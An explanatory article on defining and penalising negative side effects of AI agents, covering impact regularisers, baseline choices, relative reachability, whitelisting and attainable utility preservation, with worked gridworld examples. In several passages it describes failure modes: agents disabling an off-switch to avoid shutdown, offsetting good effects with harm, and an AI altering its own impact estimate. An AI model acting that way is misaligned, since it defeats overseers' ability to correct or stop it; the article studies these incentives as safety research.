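# Defining the negative side effects of AI agents: impact penalties, empowerment and the case for a more abstract definition

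## The problem of side effects and the terms needed to state it

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. A side effect is, roughly, a change that the agent causes and that was not part of its task. A negative side effect is one that is bad for someone whose interests count. Researchers usually introduce the idea with a robot and a vase. The designer wants the robot on the other side of a room and rewards it for being there. A vase stands on the shortest path, and going round it would take slightly longer, so the robot goes straight on and breaks it. The robot has not malfunctioned, because its reward depends only on its position and not on the state of the vase.

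There are several methods for limiting side effects, but in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) found no consensus on what formal problem those methods solve.

### Objectives that leave things out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) attributes negative side effects to the designer specifying the wrong objective, so the harm would follow even if the agent learned perfectly from unlimited data. The paper distinguishes this problem from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by a trick that defeats the point of the task, like a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. The vase-breaking robot does complete its task of crossing the room, but it damages something else in the process.

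In their version, the robot has to move a box across the room, and a vase of water is in the way. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. An agent that maximises it will severely disrupt those other aspects for even a tiny advantage in the task. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can be sure of having listed every such harm. The designer meant something closer to "do the task, subject to common sense about everything else".

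*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects cases from outside the laboratory. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. This second hazard was discovered only after people in Asia began using the machines. Designers miss such hazards because homes differ from test sites and buyers may have different customs from the people who build the product. Users may also differ in which side effects they tolerate. Most of the research concerns side effects that don't interfere with the task itself, which are hard to spot at design time because the agent still appears to succeed.

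Designers could fix side effects separately for each task, but Amodei and colleagues argued for treating them as one problem because they are similar across very different tasks. Knocking over furniture is probably bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning, so a general remedy might carry over from one task to another.

They also had a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average. The present state of an environment may already reflect what people want, and a random change to something in fairly good order is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. The vase is on its table because somebody put it there. This justifies a default suspicion of change, but the premise that things are already in good order holds better for a tidy office than for a flooded cellar. Even if side effects are bad on average, a particular one can be good, as when a robot lets fresh air into a stuffy room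 while passing through the door.

### The vocabulary of decision processes

Most of this research uses the language of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The underlying model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. "Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the present state and action. As the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains, the state must therefore include everything about the past that affects the future.

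| Term | Meaning | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation at one step | $s$ |
| Action | What the agent does at that step | $a$ |
| Policy | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | $\pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Reward | The number that the agent receives for the state it is in | $R(s)$ |
| Discount factor | What one step of delay multiplies a reward by | $\gamma$, between 0 and 1 |
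| Value function | The discounted reward to expect in total, from a given state, under a given policy | $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \mid s_0 = s\right]$ |
| Q-value | The same total when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows the policy | $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$ |

Here $s'$ is the state that the action leads to, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over any randomness. An asterisk in place of $\pi$ marks the best that any policy can achieve, so $V^{*}(s)$ is the value of state $s$ to an agent that acts optimally from there on. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) sets out these standard definitions in full, but with a reward that depends on the action as well as the state. The table follows Turner and colleagues, who define the reward as a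 function of the current state alone.

The textbook chapter also advises designers to use the reward to convey what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. The advice is sound, but because the reward leaves the method open, the agent may choose one that breaks the vase.

### A world with eight states

Researchers often study side effects in small simulated worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of such test environments, includes one modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban. A box blocks the agent's way, and the shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has designed similar tests, defended them in an interview on the podcast AXRP. She argued that people can tell beforehand what a sensible agent would do in a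 toy world, so they can check whether a proposed method produces that behaviour. She conceded that such worlds are sometimes too simple and that some results are artefacts of the layout.

The vase case can be modelled in an even smaller world. Four positions lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and the vase is either intact or broken, which gives eight states. The robot starts at position 1 with the vase intact. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring position. From position 2 it can also rush to position 4 in a single step, which breaks the vase permanently. The reward is 1 whenever the robot is at position 4 and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9.

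A robot that has reached position 4 and stays there collects 1 at every step, which comes to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Being one step away is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and being two steps away is worth 8.1. The choice that matters comes at position 2, where the Q-values, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, are these:

| Action at position 2, vase intact | New state | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
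| Rush | Position 4, vase broken | 9 |
| Step right | Position 3, vase intact | 8.1 |
| Stay | Position 2, vase intact | 8.1 |
| Step left | Position 1, vase intact | 7.29 |

Rushing is better by 0.9 because the agent arrives one step earlier. At each of the four positions, $V^{*}$ is the same whether the vase is intact or broken, which is the indifference that Amodei and colleagues described.

Now suppose the owner's real preferences add $w$ for every step at which the vase is intact. From position 2, walking is then worth $8.1 + 10w$ and rushing is worth $9 + w$, so walking is better when $w$ exceeds 0.1. The stated reward therefore produces the wrong choice even if the owner cares only slightly more than a tenth as much about the vase as about having the robot in place. When $w$ is below 0.1, rushing is still better, even if the owner would somewhat prefer the vase intact.

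In this world the robot's model includes the vase, but its reward does not. Saisubramanian and colleagues stress a different failure, in which the model itself omits the object. If we remove the vase from the states, four states remain, and rushing is just a fast way to move. No calculation within that model could then show how rushing affects the vase.

### Three questions that a definition has to answer

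An effect is a difference, so a definition must specify what to compare the actual course of events with. The choice matters little in the eight-state world, because the vase never breaks by itself. It would matter if a cat were going to knock the vase over at the tenth step. A broken vase at the end would then be a change from the starting state, but not from what would have happened without the robot, whether the robot or the cat broke it. Many researchers compare with a no-op, an action that stands for doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) gives the no-op the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

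The robot's arrival at position 4 is an effect of its actions but not a side effect, because the designer wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking a vase, which a robot can avoid when crossing a room, with breaking eggs, which it cannot avoid when making an omelette. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna accordingly described a side effect as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead define a negative side effect as any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones, even if it is unavoidable. Both definitions cover the broken vase. But if every road to the destination has puddles, a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians has a negative side effect under Saisubramanian's definition and arguably none under Krakovna's, because no dry route existed.

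Whether a side effect is bad can depend on whom it affects. Amodei and colleagues treated avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to other parties, and added: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." But people seldom all like the same things, and *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that a positive effect for one agent may be a negative effect for another. Breaking the vase, for example, may upset its owner but relieve the person who had to dust it.

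Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, doubted that side effects can be defined before settling which effects are bad. A butterfly's wingbeat may alter all the weather on Earth a year later, but it probably should not count as a side effect, whereas steering a hurricane into a major city should. Both change a great deal, and the difference seems to be that people care only about the hurricane. Krakovna agreed that a measure of impact probably cannot be useful without some information about human preferences.

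*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects for software agents without reference to whether they are bad. It calls an action "side-effect-bearing" if it meets two conditions. Compared with a no-op, the action must alter the probabilities for at least one outside component named in a contract, such as a financial ledger, a database or a message to a third party. The agent must also be unable to undo the change alone within agreed limits of time and cost. The definition has an explicit baseline and a list of what counts, but it does not separate unwanted effects from the intended results of a task. A payment that the user requested meets both conditions as easily as a payment made in error, if neither can be recalled. This may be all that an insurer needs to know which actions carry exposure.

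### Three levels of abstraction

Treatments of side effects also differ in how abstract they are. The most concrete is a list of forbidden outcomes. In the eight-state world, the designer could subtract 1 from the reward in each of the four states where the vase is broken, and the robot would walk. Such a list works only for the outcomes on it. Schimpf and Fluri explain in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that the world has practically infinitely many states, that people can assign well-judged values to only a small share of them, and that the rest may include a catastrophe. They conclude that designers need a way to assign values to many states at once.

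A general penalty formula does that, at a medium level of abstraction. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty, known as an impact regulariser, from the task reward. The penalty is a multiple of the distance between the actual state and a comparison state. The formula has no term for vases, but with a suitable measure of distance it penalises the robot for breaking one. Other proposals at this level penalise the agent's empowerment, a measure of its influence over its surroundings.

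An abstract definition provides a standard for judging the formulas themselves. Turner and colleagues, for example, define a negative side effect as one that reduces the value the agent could still achieve under the true reward function. No robot can compute this loss directly, because it doesn't know the true reward. Some researchers nonetheless argue that a definition of this kind has to come before any penalty, and the vase world illustrates how they might use it. If the owner's $w$ is 0, a penalty that makes the robot walk round the vase wastes 0.9 in value. If $w$ is 0.3, a penalty too weak to stop the rush loses the owner 1.8.

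## Impact regularisers and the choice of a baseline

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most impact regularisers. In simplified notation it is

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$, which is compared with a baseline state $b_t$. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the two states as a number. The strength parameter $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much is subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation. Designers can choose each part separately, so researchers can change one at a time to see which causes a fault.

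Many safety methods constrain the agent rather than penalise it. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because constraints are too rigid as a general rule. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't break an egg, so it can't make an omelette however much the designer rewards one. A penalty can be smaller than the large reward for the omelette and still larger than the small gain from walking through a vase. The formula therefore separates intended effects from side effects only by whether the reward exceeds the penalty, without describing either kind of effect.

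### Impact over billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered very powerful systems with simple goals, which could, for example, filter spam by shutting down the internet. They gave the AI the utility function $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ represents the goal, $R$ the impact and $\mu$ the strength of the penalty. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that success at the goal could never outweigh a large enough impact.

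Their baseline is the world in which the AI is never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined that the start signal passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives and $\neg X$ the event that it does not. The AI then compares its predictions for the world in each case.

At the level of atoms, the two worlds differ everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to ignore whether the atoms of the US president are slightly further to the left, but not whether the AI has eliminated humanity. Their answer was to describe the world by an enormous list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They called this approach "twenty billion questions". If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the impact is the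 largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such list:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The AI only needs to estimate these variables, so nobody has to measure them. The hope is that any plan for gaining great power would disturb at least some of them. Designers must leave out variables tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption. Because the formula compares probabilities, it also excludes changes that the AI could not have predicted. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, which happens to swing a very close election. The consequence is large, but many other small events could have produced it, so making the breakfast should count as low impact.

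How well an impact penalty works depends heavily on who picks the variables it measures. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat an objection to just listing large physical objects. Suppose the AI's actions unbalance the Earth very slightly and this shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. The list is useful only if it reflects what people care about, but a general penalty was meant to spare designers from spelling that out.

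Armstrong and Levinstein also left open how such an AI could be useful. Even the news that it had done something might influence economic policy or the later development of AI, so every useful action might count as high impact. They considered exempting the AI's messages from the penalty, but an exempt message could itself be dangerous. Another scheme uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each computes one coordinate and considers only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser misses, so each AI can count its own output as low impact, but with both running, the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running. An AI able to modify itself might also change its own estimate of $R$.

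### The starting state and the sushi belt

Later researchers tested penalties in small simulated worlds and found that the choice of baseline caused some odd behaviour. The simplest baseline is the starting state, $b_t = s_0$. It works well when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a conveyor-belt restaurant to test what happens when it isn't. The belt moves a dish of sushi one square each time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward at a goal square, which it can reach in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the food.

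With two of the three deviation measures tested, relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent took the sushi off the belt. Both measures count the options that have been lost. Eating the sushi would have permanently moved the world away from its starting state, so the agent lowered its penalty by preventing the meal, which is an example of interference. With the third, cruder measure, which depends only on how hard it is to return to the starting state, the agent left the sushi alone. This result does not count in the measure's favour, because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was at its maximum throughout.

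Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) turned this into a formal test in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The test removes the task reward and keeps only the part of the reward meant to discourage side effects. If some policy then scores higher than the default policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. In the restaurant, an agent with no task would score higher by removing the sushi than by standing still.

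### The world without the agent and the vase belt

The inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the state the world would have reached by step $t$ if the agent had taken only no-ops. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer counts as a deviation. In the restaurant experiment, every penalty with this baseline performed almost perfectly.

A second conveyor belt example shows the weakness of this baseline. The belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. An episode lasts 20 steps. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an agent that rescues it deviates from the baseline for the rest of the episode once the vase would have broken. Suppose, for illustration, that this would have happened at step 5 and that each later step with an intact vase carries a penalty of 1. If the agent leaves the vase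 off the belt, it scores $50 - 15 = 35$. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 8, it is penalised for only two steps and scores 48.

This behaviour is called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues observed it in most versions of the penalty that penalised the agent for removing the vase. Versions that penalised only irreversible losses did not produce it, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so there was no penalty to offset. The same incentive could be much more serious outside a toy world. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, imagined an agent that cures cancer and then kills an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low.

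*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's latest action with that of doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, at the step when it does so. From then on, the vase stays intact if the agent does nothing, so breaking it would be penalised as a new deviation. The stepwise baseline also takes account of other people's responses to the agent. Once they have adapted to what it did, the world in which it never acted is a poor guide to what should be left alone.

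Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. Their standard agent, which used the stepwise baseline, passed all five of their tests. The agent blocked a pallet already on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state, and rescued the vase and then put it back when the baseline was inaction. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern on their two belts. Since the two teams used separate implementations, the faults probably come from the baselines.

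### Delayed effects

The basic stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would not save it, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and the agent receives no penalty. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The penalty compares a rollout that begins after the agent's action with one that begins after a no-op. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

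Turner and colleagues give a case in which the rollout makes a large difference. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps, and the penalty measures changes in its ability to stay switched on. If the agent disables the switch at step 1, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at step 2. With a rollout, the comparison is with actual shutdown, and the penalty is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. Their agent without rollouts disabled the switch at ordinary penalty strengths, and the version with rollouts did not.

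Even with rollouts, an agent may let its own earlier action cause damage that it could still prevent. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted under her user name, Vika (2020), describes this problem with an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. In the version in Krakovna and colleagues' paper on future tasks, the wind will knock over a vase in the house if the door stays open. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

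The second example in Krakovna's post is a car that accelerates towards a pedestrian crossing. After the car has picked up speed, doing nothing means driving through the red light and hitting the pedestrian. The agent was already penalised for that outcome when it accelerated, so running the light now adds no further penalty, while braking would probably bring a new one.

The inaction baseline handles both cases correctly, because the vase and the pedestrian are unharmed if the agent never acts. The table shows how an agent behaves under each baseline, assuming its deviation measure registers the change.

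| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | Closes the door |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | Leaves the door open |

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. Lindner and colleagues call both actions offsetting, but consider only closing the door desirable. Opening the door was just a means to the task, whereas keeping the vase safe was the point of it. None of the three baselines captures this distinction.

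Vika proposed using the task reward to prevent offsetting. The designer would return to the inaction baseline and reward the agent at every step at which the vase is safe, rather than only once for rescuing it. The agent would then lose the later rewards if it put the vase back in danger. Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept new side effects to obtain it. Second, many tasks have no distinct completed state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

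They suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to identify the consequences of reaching the goal. The baseline would protect those consequences and let the agent undo everything else. They could explain how this would work for a task with a single goal state, but not for tasks that earn reward bit by bit. Two years later, Naiff and Goel considered having the agent compare a whole plan, lasting a fixed number of steps, with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close doors behind it, but not to reverse old changes that people had come to rely on. It might still put a rescued vase back within the period, and it would miss any harm that came after the period ended. Naiff and Goel thought this might be an acceptable compromise.

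### When doing nothing is harmful

Both inaction baselines assume that an idle agent is harmless. That holds for a cleaning robot but not for an agent driving round a bend, where doing nothing sends the car off the road. Compared with a crash, almost anything the agent does looks harmless. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a stepwise penalty would not apply to spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it anyway.

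Setting the baseline at the beginning of the journey helps if the car was parked but not, as Lindner and colleagues note, if the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed. Rollouts have a related defect because they assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent considering a jump therefore has to evaluate it as though it could not prepare to land.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy. In the paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues instead use the baseline to represent what happens by default, however bad, in order to filter out events that the agent did not cause. If somebody would have died even if the agent had never been deployed, the death isn't a side effect of the agent. This reasoning is convincing for events that are independent of the agent, like the meal in the restaurant. It is less convincing for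 the stepwise baseline on the bend, where a crash is the default only because the agent has already driven the car there.

The obvious fix is a better default, such as "follow the road", but someone has to write one for each kind of task, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. In the discussion below Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens and comparing the agent's actions with that policy, which would also have to be safe on bends.

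### Setting the strength

Even with a good baseline and deviation measure, the penalty works only if $\lambda$ is neither too low nor too high. The eight-state vase world shows both failures. Suppose the robot starts at position 1 and the baseline is inaction, so in the baseline world it stays there and the vase stays intact. Let the deviation be 1 whenever the robot is away from position 1, plus 1 whenever the vase is broken. The discounted totals for the three sensible plans are as follows.

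| Plan from position 1 | Task reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Step to position 2, then rush | 8.1 | $17.1\lambda$ |
| Walk all the way | 7.29 | $9\lambda$ |
| Stay at position 1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase if $\lambda$ is below 0.1, walks if it is between 0.1 and 0.81, and never leaves if it is higher. Suppose instead that a broken vase adds only 0.1 to the deviation, so that the penalty for rushing is $9.81\lambda$. Walking then beats rushing only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1, but the robot already stays where it is at any value above about 0.83. Below that it rushes and breaks the vase, so no setting produces the right behaviour.

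Armstrong and Levinstein warned of a similar problem. A designer would naturally start with a very strong penalty, at which the AI does nothing, and weaken it gradually until the AI becomes useful. They saw that the designer might take a million steps through the harmless range and then, with the next one, skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. Turner and colleagues were more hopeful, since in their experiments a designer could apparently lower $\lambda$ until the agent became effective. They used a value of 0.67. Smaller values began to bring side effects back in the box-pushing test, and above 1 the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal. The upper limit exists because the penalty is scaled to equal exactly $\lambda$ when the agent ends the episode, against a reward of 1. Knowing this limit in advance makes a safe setting easier to find.

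The experiments also relied on information that a designer may not have in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each world and kept the one with the best score. This score was hidden from the agent and represented the designer's true preferences, including those about side effects. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but a designer who could write such a score for a real environment would hardly need the penalty. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues instead chose the highest strength at which the agent could still complete the task. This rule depends only on the task, so the designer doesn't need to list side effects, but in the second version of the vase world it would select a strength at which the robot still breaks the vase.

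### Whitelisting

Turner's 2018 post proposed a different way to measure deviation, which penalises every change that is not on a whitelist. The agent divides what it observes into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class. Suppose an action lowers the probability that an object is a vase from 0.95 to 0.05 and raises the probability that it is a heap of shards by the same amount. Unless the whitelist includes the change from vase to shards, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the 0.9 that moved between the classes. Each entry on the whitelist has a direction, so the list can permit mending without permitting breaking. The designer compiles it by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes.

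TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, with artificial noise in the agent's recognition of objects. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of noise, the agent with a whitelist completed every world without breaking any. Leaving an entry off a whitelist is also less dangerous than leaving one off a list of forbidden outcomes, because the agent only misses an opportunity.

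That advantage holds only if the agent's division of the world into objects reveals the harmful changes. In Turner's example of a tiled floor, an agent that sees the floor as one object is penalised for breaking it up. If the agent later comes to see many separate tiles, it can carry them off one by one without penalty, because each remains a tile. The same whitelist then no longer protects the floor. Whitelisting can also miss the loss of information. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the agent still classes the object as a hard drive and so detects no change.

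The method also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from making changes, because it penalises changes in objects regardless of who caused them. Turner called such agents "clingy", and thought one might put everything relevant into protective stasis before starting its task. He considered allowing as many changes of each kind as would have happened without the agent, which brings back the inaction baseline.

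Researchers still disagreed about how much knowledge of objects a penalty needs. In the comments on Vika Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that a penalty has to distinguish a pedestrian who dies from a pigeon that flies off the road. Krakovna replied that a measure of lost options already makes this distinction, since killing a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon. But she agreed that impact measures probably can't do without knowledge of objects altogether.

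### The difficulties that Lindner and colleagues mapped

Lindner and colleagues discuss unsafe inaction, offsetting and the choice of $\lambda$ in their survey. They also describe a difficulty with chaotic environments, in which small causes have large and unpredictable effects. If any movement of the agent alters the weather, every action leads to a world far from the baseline. A strong penalty stops the agent from moving at all, and a weak one lets real damage through. Better prediction makes this worse, because a more capable agent foresees more of the differences it will make.

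They recommended returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities. Current methods compare the agent's actual course with a single course in which it did nothing. A better penalty would average over all outside disturbances in both cases, so that random differences in the weather largely cancel out. As far as they knew, nobody had yet built such a penalty. Naiff and Goel took the same position in 2023 and argued that a measure should count only impact that the agent can predict.

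The other main difficulty the survey raises is that a large impact isn't necessarily a bad one. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant, earning reward for its rate of production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Of the reactions that yield the product, the one with the least waste may release mostly toxic substances, while another releases a greater mass of harmless oxygen. The penalty then favours the toxic reaction. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste in place. The same kind of penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost. Lindner and colleagues considered attainable utility a partial remedy, because a designer can choose its value functions to reflect which effects are worse, but they thought that choosing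 them well was still an open problem.

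## Measuring impact by the options that are lost

Penalizing the mass of waste works poorly because mass has little to do with what anyone can do afterwards. Krakovna, Turner and their co-authors instead measured impact by what remains possible. By this measure, breaking a vase has a large impact because nobody can restore it, while moving it to another shelf has a small impact because the agent can move it back.

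The simplest measure of this kind is unreachability, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Its weakness is that the first irreversible action already brings the maximum penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. Once it has broken one, it can set fire to the kitchen without any further penalty.

### Relative reachability

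In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed counting every state that has become harder to reach, not just the baseline. Let $\rho(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals $\gamma^{n}$ if the agent needs $n$ steps to get there by the fastest route, and 0 if it can never get there. (If the world is random, $\rho$ is an average.) The relative reachability penalty for being in state $s_t$ when the baseline is $b_t$ is

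$$d_{RR}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

In the undiscounted version, $\gamma$ is 1 and a state is either reachable or not. In the eight-state vase world, a robot at position 2 with the vase intact can reach all eight states, since it can walk to any position, either with the vase intact or after breaking it by rushing. Once it rushes, it can reach only the four states with a broken vase. It has lost four of the eight states, so the penalty is 0.5. If it steps right to position 3 instead, it can still reach all eight, so the penalty is 0.

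With a discount factor of 0.9, distance matters too. From position 2, the reachabilities of the four intact states are 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which sum to 3.61. The rush reduces all four to 0, so the penalty is $3.61/8 \approx 0.45$. Now a step to the right also has a small penalty, about 0.06, because some states are one step further away.

The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose a room contains many vases that the robot can break independently. Each broken vase halves the number of states within reach, so the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and the second adds 0.25. The tenth adds only about 0.001, so a robot that has already broken nine vases has almost no reason to avoid breaking another.

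### A reward for future tasks

Relative reachability matched people's intuitions about vases and boxes, but it lacked a derivation. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues started from a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They gave the agent an extra reward for its ability to complete a future task that it doesn't yet know:

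$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^{*}(s)$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach one goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability of that task. All goal states were equally likely in the experiments. The optimal value $V_i^{*}(s)$ is $\gamma^{n}$ when the goal is $n$ steps from $s$. The chance that the current task ends at this step is $D(s)$, which is 1 in a final state and $1-\gamma$ elsewhere. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter.

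In the vase world, the sum is about 0.84 at position 2 with the vase intact, 0.80 after the robot steps right and 0.43 after it rushes. From position 2, the robot rushes if $\beta$ is below about 3, walks if $\beta$ is between about 3 and about 100, and gives up on the task if $\beta$ is higher.

This basic version gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Suppose the world will change irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with no task gains by preventing the change, unless future tasks set in the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks set in the first. To fix this, the paper adds an imaginary reference agent, which starts each future task from the state that the baseline policy would have reached. The real agent is rewarded only when both agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing from keeping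 open an option that would have closed anyway.

In a deterministic world, the modified reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability. In the vase world, for example, if the robot starts at position 2 and the baseline is inaction, the sum is 0.84 for an idle robot and 0.39 after the rush. The difference is 0.45, the same as the discounted penalty above. Krakovna and colleagues also used the new derivation to prove that the modified reward gives an agent no incentive to interfere in a deterministic environment. They left the general random case for later work. The difficulty of defining a side effect now lies in choosing $F$, since somebody has to decide which future tasks to consider and how likely each one is.

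### Attainable utility preservation

Turner proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in the post *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He objected that relative reachability depends on a sensible division of the world into states and a good measure of the distance between them. AUP instead uses a set of auxiliary rewards and penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue each one. The designer doesn't know the correct reward function, but *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) argues that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even if that goal is not in the set.

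Suppose there are $N$ auxiliary rewards, and let $Q_i^{*}$ be the best Q-value attainable under the $i$-th of them. Taking action $a$ instead of the no-op $\varnothing$ changes that value by $\Delta_i(s,a) = Q_i^{*}(s,a) - Q_i^{*}(s,\varnothing)$. In the simpler form that Turner and his co-authors used in 2020, the agent receives the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the average size of these changes:

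$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i(s,a)|$$

The baseline is therefore stepwise inaction. The 2019 version also divided the penalty by the sum of the no-op Q-values to allow for rewards measured on different scales.

Suppose the vase world has two auxiliary rewards. One gives 1 for each step the vase is intact, and the other gives 1 for each step the robot is at position 4.

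| Action | Change in Q-value, vase intact | Change in Q-value, robot at position 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush from 2 to 4 | 10 to 1 | 8.1 to 9 | $(9 + 0.9)/2 = 4.95$ |
| Step from 2 to 3 | None | None | 0 |
| Step from 3 to 4 | None | 8.1 to 9 | $(0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45$ |

The first step to the right has no penalty because positions 2 and 3 are both one move from position 4. If the task also gives a reward of 1 per step at position 4, rushing from position 2 has a total value of $9 - 4.95\lambda$. Walking has a value of $8.1 - 0.405\lambda$, since its only penalty, $0.45\lambda$, comes one step later and is discounted by 0.9. The robot walks when $\lambda$ is between about 0.2 and 20, and stays where it is when $\lambda$ is higher. If it starts at position 1, the upper limit falls to about 9.5, because the step to position 2 brings it closer to position 4 and so also has a penalty.

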